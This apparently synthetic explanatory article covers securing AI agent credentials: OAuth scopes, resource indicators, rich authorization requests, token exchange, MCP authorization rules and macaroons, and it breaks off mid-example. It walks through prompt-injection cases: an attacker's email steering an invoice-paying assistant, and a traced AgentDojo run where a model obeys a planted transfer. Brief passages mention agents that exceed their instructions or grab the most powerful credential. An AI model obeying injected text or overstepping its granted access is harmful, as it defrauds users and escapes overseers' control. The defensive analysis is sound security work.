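# Scoped delegation, sender-constrained tokens and secret vaults for AI agent credentials

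## Agent credentials and the ways an attacker can abuse them

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and services. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Useful actions tend to involve somebody's account, such as reading a mailbox, paying a bill or changing a file in a company's cloud storage. To take these actions, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, API key, access token or other data that a service accepts as proof of permission.

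Engineers developed ways to give software credentials securely long before AI agents existed. They limit what a token permits and how one program may pass that authority to another. They also bind tokens to cryptographic keys, so that a stolen token is useless without its key, and keep secrets in vaults or behind proxies, out of reach of the program that uses them. Engineers developed these defences for programs whose behaviour a developer had fixed in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses actions partly based on text it reads while working, some of it written by strangers.

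A user might ask an assistant to pay one supplier invoice of 1,240 euros and email the supplier a confirmation. The assistant can read the user's mailbox, make payments from the company's bank account and send mail. The mailbox contains the invoice and an email from an attacker with instructions meant for the assistant.

### From a tool call to a payment

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model emits a structured request for one of them (a tool call), and ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. That code, called the runtime, contacts the bank, so the model never does. The runtime may also hold the credentials.

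The invoice payment works roughly as follows. The model reads the email and writes a tool call that names the payment function, the sum of 1,240 euros and the payee's account number. The runtime turns this into a web request to the bank and attaches the credential. The bank's service checks whether the credential is genuine, current and valid for payments, then pays or refuses. The response is added to the model's input, and the model moves on to the confirmation email. The credential need not pass through the model, although in practice secrets often leak into logs and into the text the model reads.

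The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that a service issues to a customer and the customer's software sends with each call. Keys tend to stay valid for years, and many allow every action the account can take.

OAuth, the main standard for delegated access on the web, exists because people used to hand their passwords to other companies' applications. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed the problems with this. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

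OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential and involves four parties. The resource owner is the user. The client is the application requesting access, which for an agent is the runtime. The authorization server obtains the user's approval and issues tokens. The resource server, or service, holds the data or performs the action. In the usual flow, the client sends the user to the authorization server to log in and approve the request, so the client never receives the user's password. The client then receives a code that represents the approval and exchanges it for an access token.

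An access token is the credential that a client sends to the service with each request. It has a set lifetime and one or more scopes, which are labels for classes of permitted operations, such as reading mail. Because access tokens are often short-lived, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client sends only to that server to get new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. Anyone who copies a refresh token and can pass the server's checks on the client may keep access long after the current access token expires.

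Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that anyone who holds them can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The client sends the token in a header of the web request, after the word "Bearer". An API key can also be used by anyone who holds it.

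Jones and Hardt also define three error codes for a service to use when it refuses a request. One is for malformed requests, one is for tokens that are expired, revoked or otherwise invalid, and one is for requests that need more privileges than the token provides. None of them covers a well-formed request, with a valid token and sufficient scope, that the user would have objected to.

### Text that steers the agent

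The attacker's email uses prompt injection, which is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user or operator. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker adds instructions to the user's own input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. The email is an indirect injection. Its author needs only the user's email address, not access to the assistant or an account at the bank.

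Researchers test agents on similar errands in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated environments for measuring prompt injection, one of which is a bank. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces a single failure there. The user asks how much they spent on a New Year's gift for a friend, and the agent fetches the recent transactions. The subject line of one small payment contains a message that claims to be from the user and tells the assistant to first send money to an unfamiliar account. The undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, obeys. It also answers the gift question correctly, so the user gets the reply they wanted. This is one trace from a small model, chosen to demonstrate a defence, and it doesn't show how often a large current model would fail. It does show that a message in one small payment can be enough when an agent that only needs to read transactions can also send money.

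Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the problem in December 2025 by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping the command and the typed text apart, but a language model offers no such separation. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, filters that detect injections, training that ranks instructions above data, and markings that show the model which text is data all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The agency concluded that such attacks may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection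 risks*.

Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would still be vulnerable to an invoice with the wrong account number. Kim and colleagues list a separate attack in which the malicious text contains only a false value, for instance in a sensitive financial field. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves unspecified. It classes the request to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt" as open in its parameters, because the user has specified the action but the agent must rely on the file for the details.

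### The confused deputy

The NCSC suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. The article describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the language and write them to its own file in SYSX. To allow this, the operating system gave the compiler a "home files license", a special permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The compiler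 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none of them adequate. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reason to use them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access might want output there. It could check for the billing file by name, but would then need a new check for each sensitive file that anyone added. The code was correct until the compiler received the extra permission.

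Hardy attributed the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had both the customer's authority and its own, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the bills.

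The invoice assistant works in much the same way, because its power to pay comes from the user but the account number comes from an email. An assistant that only summarised mail would have been fairly harmless. Connecting it to the bank made it dangerous, even though the summarising didn't change. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in separate pieces of code, whereas a model takes in the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text. Switching between sets of permissions would do little good if the model chose which set to use, since the injected text can influence that choice too.

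A deputy can misuse its permissions even when its input contains no hidden command. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security vendor Token Security, gave a hypothetical example in Help Net Security's April 2026 interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. A support ticket asks for an urgent password reset on an administrator's account and gives the account number. An intake agent extracts the number and passes the task to a second agent, which has permission to reset anyone's password and does so. Neither agent checks whether the sender has any right to that account.

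### An untrusted requester

An agent may also misuse credentials without an attacker's involvement. In March 2026 a working group of the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind a widely used login protocol, told the US standards agency NIST that agents may pursue aims at odds with the user's even when nobody is manipulating them. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) lists among its threats an agent that chooses the most powerful credential available and uses it for something the user never intended. During 2026 AI developers also disclosed several incidents in which their own agents went beyond the systems they were supposed to work on, with no outside attacker steering them.

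A careful design treats the agent as an untrusted requester, because an attacker, or a model exceeding its instructions, may have chosen any request the agent makes. This is a stricter assumption than the usual one about client software. Ordinary access control checks a caller's identity and permissions, and an agent under prompt injection can still pass both checks.

### Four abuses of the same access

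The attacker's email could aim at several different things, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

Excess authority means permissions beyond what the task needs. To pay the invoice, the assistant needs to read one email, make one payment of 1,240 euros to one account, and send one message to one address. Its credentials also let it read years of correspondence, pay other sums to other people, and write to anybody. An agent's grant is the full set of actions its credentials permit at a given moment. Excess authority is a fault in the grant, and it is harmless until it is used. If the attacker emails a request for every message that mentions a password, an assistant whose grant covered only the supplier's messages would have very little to send.

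In credential theft, the attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. The email might contain instructions for the assistant to open the configuration file where the runtime stores the bank's API key and paste the file's contents into the confirmation message. The attacker can then call the bank's API from their own computer, without the assistant, as often as they like until someone revokes the key.

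The attacker may also want access that the assistant does not yet have. For example, the runtime may give the assistant a browser in which the user is already logged in, and the email may link to a "new billing portal". The link opens an OAuth approval page where the attacker's application requests permission to read the mailbox, and the assistant approves it. The authorization server then issues a new token to the attacker's application, apparently with the user's consent and without anyone copying an existing credential. This type of abuse is the acquisition of new authority, in which someone leads an agent to obtain or approve access that its task did not include.

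Authorised misuse is a harmful request that is correctly authenticated and within the permissions granted to the agent. For example, a fraudulent email says that a supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number, and the assistant pays 1,240 euros into it. The amount is correct and the token is genuine, so the bank has little basis for refusing the payment.

Excess authority can overlap with the other three categories because it describes the grant, while they describe what somebody does. For example, a transfer of 50,000 euros to a stranger is authorised misuse that excess authority made possible, and a tighter grant would have prevented it. A grant limited to one payment of up to 1,240 euros would still have allowed the diverted payment of 1,240 euros. That payment would fail only if the grant also named the payee, and somebody would then have had to get the right account number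 from a source other than the mailbox.

### How agents hold credentials now

The OpenID Foundation's working group calls the sharing of human logins the most pressing threat to agent systems today, ahead of any novel exploit. Its members report that people give agents their own passwords, API keys, OAuth tokens and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. They describe private equity firms whose assistants read email and documents under a partner's login while examining a possible acquisition, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute every action to the human, so an investigator cannot tell which of the two acted. These are practitioners' observations, and the working group gives no count. Hardt criticised the same arrangement in 2012, but the credentials now go to a language model.

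Counts do exist for one part of the field, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is the program on the tool's side. It offers the agent a function such as "make payment" and calls the bank when the agent uses it. The figures usually cited for how these servers hold credentials come from one vendor's study, which reported that 53% rely on static secrets and 8.5% use OAuth.

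*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a survey by Astrix, a company that sells credential security for agents. Astrix downloaded the README files, or introductory notes, of 5,205 GitHub repositories for MCP servers and had a language model classify them. About 88% of the servers mentioned credentials. About 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% relied on OAuth, and 26.4% mentioned credentials of a kind that the classifier could not identify. Among servers with an API key, 79% read it from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

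These percentages are approximate. Skverer reports that about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than 4,000 projects. The sample favoured popular repositories, and a README describes how to set a program up, which may differ from how a company runs it. The many servers whose credential type the classifier could not identify could also shift the balance. Still, among those it could identify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and plausible classification errors are unlikely to reverse that.

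For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for live servers and confirmed each with a protocol handshake. Of 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a static token or key. The OAuth figure is not directly comparable with the 8.5% reported seven months earlier, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues looked at servers reachable over a network, whereas much of the code on GitHub runs on the user's own machine. They also measured how clients authenticate to the MCP server, while Skverer mostly examined what credentials the server needs to reach services such as a bank or mailbox. The same server can require OAuth from its clients and use a static key to reach the bank.

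The 40% without authentication may be less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records open to anyone who connected. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher working alone, found no OAuth on 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers audited in July 2026. That figure includes both servers with static keys and servers with no protection. The sample may also over-represent servers that let strangers connect, because the audit involved active testing.

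Static keys persist partly because many services offer nothing else, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out. The MCP server then has to ask the user for a long-lived key, which sits in a configuration file. The security firm saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Another reason is time pressure. According to the OpenID Foundation, identity teams report getting only days to connect an agent to company systems, so they use the keys they already have.

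Moving to OAuth does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers they could test end to end, and 325 flaws in total. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen production systems that keep tokens that last four months in a vault for agents to use, although the working group wants most tokens to expire within minutes.

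In a vendor survey like Astrix's, Token Security found that 51% of the external actions available to chatbots with tool access relied on hard-coded credentials. It also found that 65.4% of those chatbots had never been used, though their credentials remained live.

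## What scopes and audiences permit

An OAuth scope is a label for a class of permitted operations, and each authorization server defines its own scopes. If the bank in the invoice example offers a scope called `payments:write`, a token with that scope lets the assistant make payments from the user's account. The scope doesn't specify a payee, amount or purpose, or limit the number of payments, so the bank can't check these details against the token.

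*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a kind of action, such as "transfer", an operator, and a complete action, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob", an operation. OAuth scopes cover operators. The researchers simulated calls that kept the operator but changed details such as the amount or recipient, and every call passed the scope check. This follows from how scopes are defined, so it would hold at any bank whose scopes work this way.

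A bank could offer narrower labels, such as one for transfers of up to 500 euros. Sharma and colleagues object that this would require a huge number of labels, because amounts and payees combine in so many ways, and that some values do not exist yet when the user grants permission. If a user tells an agent to pay "a quarter of my balance", nobody knows the figure until the agent looks up the balance. Labels therefore probably cannot describe a task exactly, but a rough limit would still be useful. A cap of 2,000 euros would let the assistant pay the invoice and would block a transfer of 50,000.

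Scopes are also separate from the user's own permissions at the service. The assistant can do only what both allow, so if the user may pay at most 5,000 euros a day, `payments:write` does not raise that limit. An assistant acting for a finance director with access to every company account can still do a great deal. If the agent has its own account, the service checks the agent's permissions instead of the user's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a company may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. That user could then get the agent to do something they could not do themselves, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

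### The service a token is for

A token's scope limits what its holder may do, and its audience is the service where it is valid. Suppose the assistant also uses a currency converter run by a stranger. If the same token worked at both the converter and the bank, the stranger could copy it from a request and send it to the bank. A token whose audience is the converter won't work at the bank, as long as the bank checks the audience.

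Resource indicators (RFC 8707) are an OAuth extension that lets a client request a token for a specific service. The client puts the service's address in a `resource` parameter when it requests the user's approval and again when it collects the token. The authorization server then issues a token for that service alone, and other services should reject it.

Restricting a token's audience stops one service from reusing the token at another. It doesn't stop a thief from copying a bank token and using it at the bank, or an assistant from following instructions in an attacker's email and paying the wrong person, because in both cases the token reaches the service it is meant for.

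### The invoice as a scope and as structured details

With a plain scope, the runtime asks the bank's authorization server for the following:

```
scope = payments:write
```

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), another OAuth extension, let the client send structured data in a parameter called `authorization_details`. Each entry has a type, and the type determines which other fields the entry can contain. A bank might accept this:

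```
authorization_details = [{
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "1240.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee_name": "Example Supplier",
  "payee_account": "NL00BANK0123456789"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these values to the user for approval, and the bank compares each payment with them. The table shows which requests would still succeed with each version. It assumes that the bank is the audience of both tokens and that the user's own permissions cover all the payments.

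| Request | Scope `payments:write` | Structured details |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier 1,240 euros | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay a stranger 50,000 euros | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay 1,240 euros to an account other than the approved one | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay the supplier 1,240 euros a second time | Allowed | Allowed, unless the bank limits the approval to one payment |
| Pay 1,240 euros to a forged account number that the user approved | Allowed | Allowed |
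| Read the user's mailbox | Refused | Refused |

With the structured version, an email that the assistant reads after approval cannot change the payee or the sum. But if the assistant copies the wrong account number from a forged invoice into the original request and the user approves it, the bank will hold the payment to that number.

Sharma and colleagues object more broadly that RFC 9396 requires the client to know every value before it asks and to get separate approval for each call, so a task with many steps becomes a series of confirmations. This is a minor problem for a single invoice whose amount and payee are known. It would be a serious one for a request to pay every invoice due this week, because the assistant would have to collect all the details first or interrupt the user for each payment.

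Structured details also leave out why the user wants the payment. Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, try to fill this gap, though neither is a standard. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would bind access tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes. *OAuth Mission* (2026) would add a separate record of the task the user approved, with its own lifecycle, so that revoking the approval stops the authorization server from issuing further tokens for that task. The proposal's basic tier would not check individual actions.

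### What MCP requires

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol, whose *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 makes authorization optional. Servers that use HTTP and support authorization should follow the specification. Servers that use standard input and output (STDIO), which typically run on the user's own machine, should not follow it and should take credentials from the environment instead.

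Model Context Protocol (2025), the June 2025 version, already contained both rules. A server open to anyone can therefore comply with the standard, and so can a local server that reads a long-lived API key from an environment variable, the usual arrangement in Skverer's survey.

Clients and servers that use authorization must follow strict rules on audience. The client must name the MCP server in the `resource` parameter, even if the authorization server does not support the parameter. The MCP server must check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. These rules cover only the connection between the client and the MCP server, so the server's own key for the bank may have no audience.

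The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients request only the scopes they need. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server refuses and should name the scopes that the request requires, and the client should ask for those. If the server names none, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use.

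The scopes a client requests depend on how the server's developer lists them. If the developer lists `files:read` and `files:write` together, a client that follows the rules will request both, even for a user who only wants to read one file. No step in the procedure compares the scopes with the user's task. The client can also request more scopes later, when an operation fails for lack of them.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six changes to authorization in the July version, including a check on which authorization server sent a response and guidance on refresh tokens. Tabata thinks none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. The specification's list of underlying standards includes RFC 8707 but not RFC 9396, so an MCP client that uses only the listed standards can ask for permission to make payments but cannot specify the payment.

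### Deriving permissions from the task

According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically configure an agent with a fixed set of credentials for every tool its role might need. Several research groups have tried to derive permissions from each task instead. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating the user's instructions into a structured permission language that people can audit, because a natural-language prompt is too vulnerable to misunderstanding and injection to set the limits itself. The projects with measured results differ mainly in where they use a language model.

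*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation program, rather than the language model, to choose an agent's scopes. The system first reads each service's public documentation to find out which scopes permit which API methods. The agent then submits a list of the calls it plans to make. The program finds the set of scopes that covers those calls with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight increases with the number of methods it permits. The user approves any scope that the agent does not already have. Software outside the agent then checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

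The calculation is difficult because services often accept several scopes for one method. Google Calendar does this for 24 of its 37 methods. To compare their program with language models, Zhu and colleagues generated artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and gave each model the plan and the table of scopes. The proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the best answer for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open-weight models did so for 20% to 34%.

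The proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much, while the open-weight models also often chose permissions too narrow for the plan to work. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT 5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as necessary, and those of the smaller Qwen3-30B permitted 2.19 times as many. These figures treat the program's answer as correct, so they measure how closely a model can match the calculation, not whether the plan was what the user wanted.

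*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorization server with a language model inside it. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent receives it. When the agent later asks for access to a tool, the model reads the original request and the tool's description and decides whether the task needs that tool. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on artificial tasks built from 12 real MCP servers, mixing correct tool requests with wrong ones, most of which were for other tools on the same server.

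On tasks that needed one tool, the model approved 99% of the necessary tools, and 93% of its approvals were correct. On tasks that needed three, it approved only 57% of the necessary tools, and 81% of its approvals were correct. Refusals have a cumulative effect because a task can fail if the agent lacks any one of its tools. When the researchers accounted for this, the rate of wrongful refusal for three-tool tasks reached 78%. On an existing public dataset, the model approved 86% of the necessary tools for three-tool tasks, probably because those tasks tended to spell out each step.

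El Helou and colleagues tried a second method on single-tool tasks. A model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and the system approves a request only if the requested tool matches that description more closely than any other available tool. This method almost never approved an unnecessary tool in the test set, but it refused 45% of the necessary ones. An operator who cares mainly about security might accept that refusal rate for a few dangerous tools, but it would make the agent close to useless for everyday work.

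Sharma and colleagues go further than either project and check the details of each call. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program, which ordinary software turns into rules for the calls the bank should expect. The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns a digitally signed balance of 1,200 dollars. When the agent asks Chase to make the payment, Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates a quarter of 1,200 and allows a payment of 300 dollars to the card. A payment of 301 dollars, or one to a different recipient, triggers a question to the user.

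The system allowed all 100 fully specified tasks in the tests, most of which came from AgentDojo, and stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task by asking the user for permission. The perfect score is partly due to the test design, because the researchers rewrote vague tasks to include the missing details and wrote the bad calls themselves. Some of these calls changed a value, some used a different tool, and some skipped a condition. None repeated a correct payment, so the results do not show whether the system limits the number of uses.

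With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. The other 29 did not, because they left out details or referred to a file. A request to pay an invoice in a mailbox would have the same problem, because the bank cannot predict what a model will read in an email, so its rules have no account number to compare with the payment. The design also requires every participating bank to run a language model, which costs 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, and to see the full text of the user's request.

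### Injected text and the choice of permissions

Zhu and colleagues give an example of how injected text can influence the choice of permissions. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying and to add this step to the plan. The agent revises its plan, so the optimisation program's input now includes a step written by the attacker. The program has not been tampered with, and it correctly works out that the new plan requires permission to delete mail.

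The defence then depends on the user, who sees a request for permission to send and delete messages and has to notice that the task did not involve deletion. In the study's worked example, the user refuses and the agent abandons the task without sending the reply. Nothing is deleted, but the email has still disrupted the user's work. The study did not measure how often such attacks succeed.

One remedy is to choose the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. The system predicts what the task will require before the repository's text or any tool output is available, and the software around the model turns that prediction into a limit on permissions for the whole task. Malicious text in the repository can still affect how the agent uses its permissions, but it cannot change that limit. Noyan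 also suggests a maximum for each job role, so that misreading the task cannot give the agent more than the role allows.

The design by El Helou and colleagues also keeps the attacker's email away from the model that decides, which sees only the user's request and the tool's description. An attacker could still reach that model through text that users sometimes paste into a request from elsewhere, or by running a malicious MCP server with a tool description that makes the tool seem relevant to everything. The researchers chose the wrong requests in their tests at random and left deliberately deceptive agents to future work. An attacker would choose the request most likely to win approval, so error rates under attack could well be higher than those they measured.

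Keeping the choice away from untrusted text causes a problem when the task depends on that text. The user's request may give the operation and the amount, but the supplier's account number is in the mailbox. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such details first, insert them into the request with highlighting, and ask the user to confirm the new wording. For the invoice, the user would be confirming an account number that the attacker may have supplied, probably without knowing the right one. The company's supplier records would be a safer source, as long as the assistant cannot edit them.

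### How coarse the available scopes are

Narrow scopes reduce excess authority, and the service enforces them regardless of what the model has read. However, developers do not always use the narrow scopes available. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read functions, but its permissions covered 50 API methods, including ones that change and delete mail, when narrower permissions covering 32 would have been enough. The connector's tools could not delete anything, so the extra permissions would mainly benefit someone who stole the token or found a flaw in the connector.

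In other cases the service offers no permission narrow enough for the task. Slack's standard permission to send a message typically lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace, even if the task involves a single colleague. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the permissions each operation requires. For reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, the choice comes down to two scopes. One permits 286 methods across 10 services, including methods that change BigQuery data. The other is read-only but permits 565 methods across 27 services.

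Neither of these scopes contains the other, so there is no single smallest permission to request. A program that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would pick the scope that can change data, while someone worried about damage would prefer the read-only one. Xu found that about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had no unique smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. The tasks came from groupings in the companies' own tables, so the percentages do not measure how often agents face this choice in practice.

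Two such permissions can differ widely in how many endpoints they reach. An application that needs to list and create permission grants on Microsoft Graph can use one permission that reaches 11 endpoints or another that reaches 355. Both count as minimal because each includes something the other lacks. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege rating, so an administrator can't tell them apart by rating alone.

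Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions. They picked a minimal option in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, compared with 70% to 83% in the MiniScope tests, although choosing from a list is easier than composing a set from a service's whole catalogue. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the numbers of operations, writes and reachable services, and the extent of administrative powers. Current models seem able to avoid permissions that are plainly too broad, but less reliable at choosing among the rest.

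Software around the model could make up for coarse scopes by checking the details of each call. Common agent frameworks do not do this by default, according to the audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). They let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, then run any call the agent makes with those tools. If the bank offers only `payments:write`, the narrowest token available for a 1,240-euro invoice also permits a 50,000-euro transfer to a stranger, and the framework will run that transfer if the agent requests it, unless the developer has added a check.

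## Passing authority from user to agent to sub-agent

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. The invoice assistant might read the email itself and leave the payment to a sub-agent. The easiest way to let the sub-agent pay is to give it a copy of the assistant's token. The sub-agent could then do everything the assistant can do, and the bank couldn't tell which of them had sent a request.

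The alternative is to issue a new token for each agent that takes on part of the task. The new token can carry less authority than the old one, and it can name the agents involved, but a mechanism that does one may not do the other.

### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) is the OAuth standard for trading one token for another. It distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the agent gets a token in the user's name, and a service such as a bank can't tell the agent's requests from the user's own. With delegation, the token names both the user and the agent, so the bank's records show that the agent made a payment on the user's behalf.

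An agent that logs in with someone's password, like the assistants the OpenID Foundation found at private equity firms, impersonates that person with all of their permissions. A token allows narrower impersonation because the authorization server can limit the token's scope or lifetime, or restrict it to a single use.

A delegated token with the scope `payments:write` allows the same payments as an impersonation token with that scope, so delegation does not in itself make an agent less powerful. With the delegated token, however, the bank can see that an agent is involved. It can record this and apply stricter rules to agents than to people, such as a lower payment limit.

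### A token exchange step by step

The assistant first calls the payment agent with a token valid for that agent. The payment agent can't use this token at the bank because the bank is not the token's audience, so the agent's runtime sends the token to the authorization server and asks for another. The request contains a subject token, which represents the user, and can also contain an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The request can also specify the scopes and the service where the runtime will use the new token. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues the new token. According to an example in the RFC's appendix, a request with a subject token and no actor token can produce only impersonation.

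The new token might contain the following data, which the authorization server signs:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "finance-user",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "iat": 1791331200,
  "exp": 1791331500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field at the top identifies the user. The outer `act` field, short for "actor", identifies the agent now using the token, and the `act` field inside it identifies the previous agent. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost one. The two times are 300 seconds apart, so this token lasts five minutes.

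The RFC requires a service to base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". The bank therefore may not refuse large payments on the grounds that the chain includes an earlier agent that reads email from strangers. For this payment, it may consider the user, the scope and the payment agent, but not the assistant that read the attacker's email. The nested record can still help an investigator after a fraudulent payment.

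A company that wants such a rule has to apply it earlier, when the payment agent asks for its token. The authorization server can refuse the exchange or issue a narrower scope, since Jones and colleagues leave that policy to whoever runs the server. They also define an optional field, `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the user. If the user's token named only the invoice assistant in that field, the server could refuse an exchange by any other agent.

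### What the exchange leaves open

RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It says only that the new token "might" be narrower, and it leaves the trust model out of scope. A careless server could accept a token that only allows reading invoices and return one that allows making payments.

A request that covers several services can also give an agent more authority than anyone intended. If a client asks for two scopes at two services, it is asking for each scope at both. Suppose an agent needs to read from a document store and write to an accounting system, and both use the scopes `read` and `write`. A single request for both scopes at both services would also let the agent change the documents and read the accounts. A separate request for each service would avoid this.

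The server should also check which program is making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

The record of agents also has weaknesses. The authorization server signs the finished token, so nobody can alter the chain afterwards, but the RFC doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. A compromised agent might submit a user's token from one task and an actor token from another, and a server that checked each token only on its own could record a delegation that never took place. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether they verify it.

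The name in the `act` field may also cover many agents. An August 2026 draft at the IETF describes platforms that host many agents for each customer, often one per channel or code repository. The person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to issue credentials for the services it will use, so in practice all the agents of an installation share one credential, and the service can't attribute an action to any one of them. A correctly nested token would then identify the installation but not the agent that made the payment.

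### Macaroons

In a token exchange, the authorization server decides how much authority to pass on. Some other tokens let the holder narrow them without contacting a server. Security researchers call this attenuation: authority can be narrowed as it is passed on, but not widened. The best-known design is the macaroon, introduced in *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014). A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a request must satisfy all of them.

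Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string called the signature. Anyone with the key can compute the signature of any message, but without it, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message or work out the key from a signature.

Suppose the bank issues macaroons. It picks a secret key K, which never leaves the bank, and an identifier for the authority it is granting. The signatures then form a chain:

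```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "payment authority 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = NL00BANK0123456789")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount = 1240.00 EUR")
```

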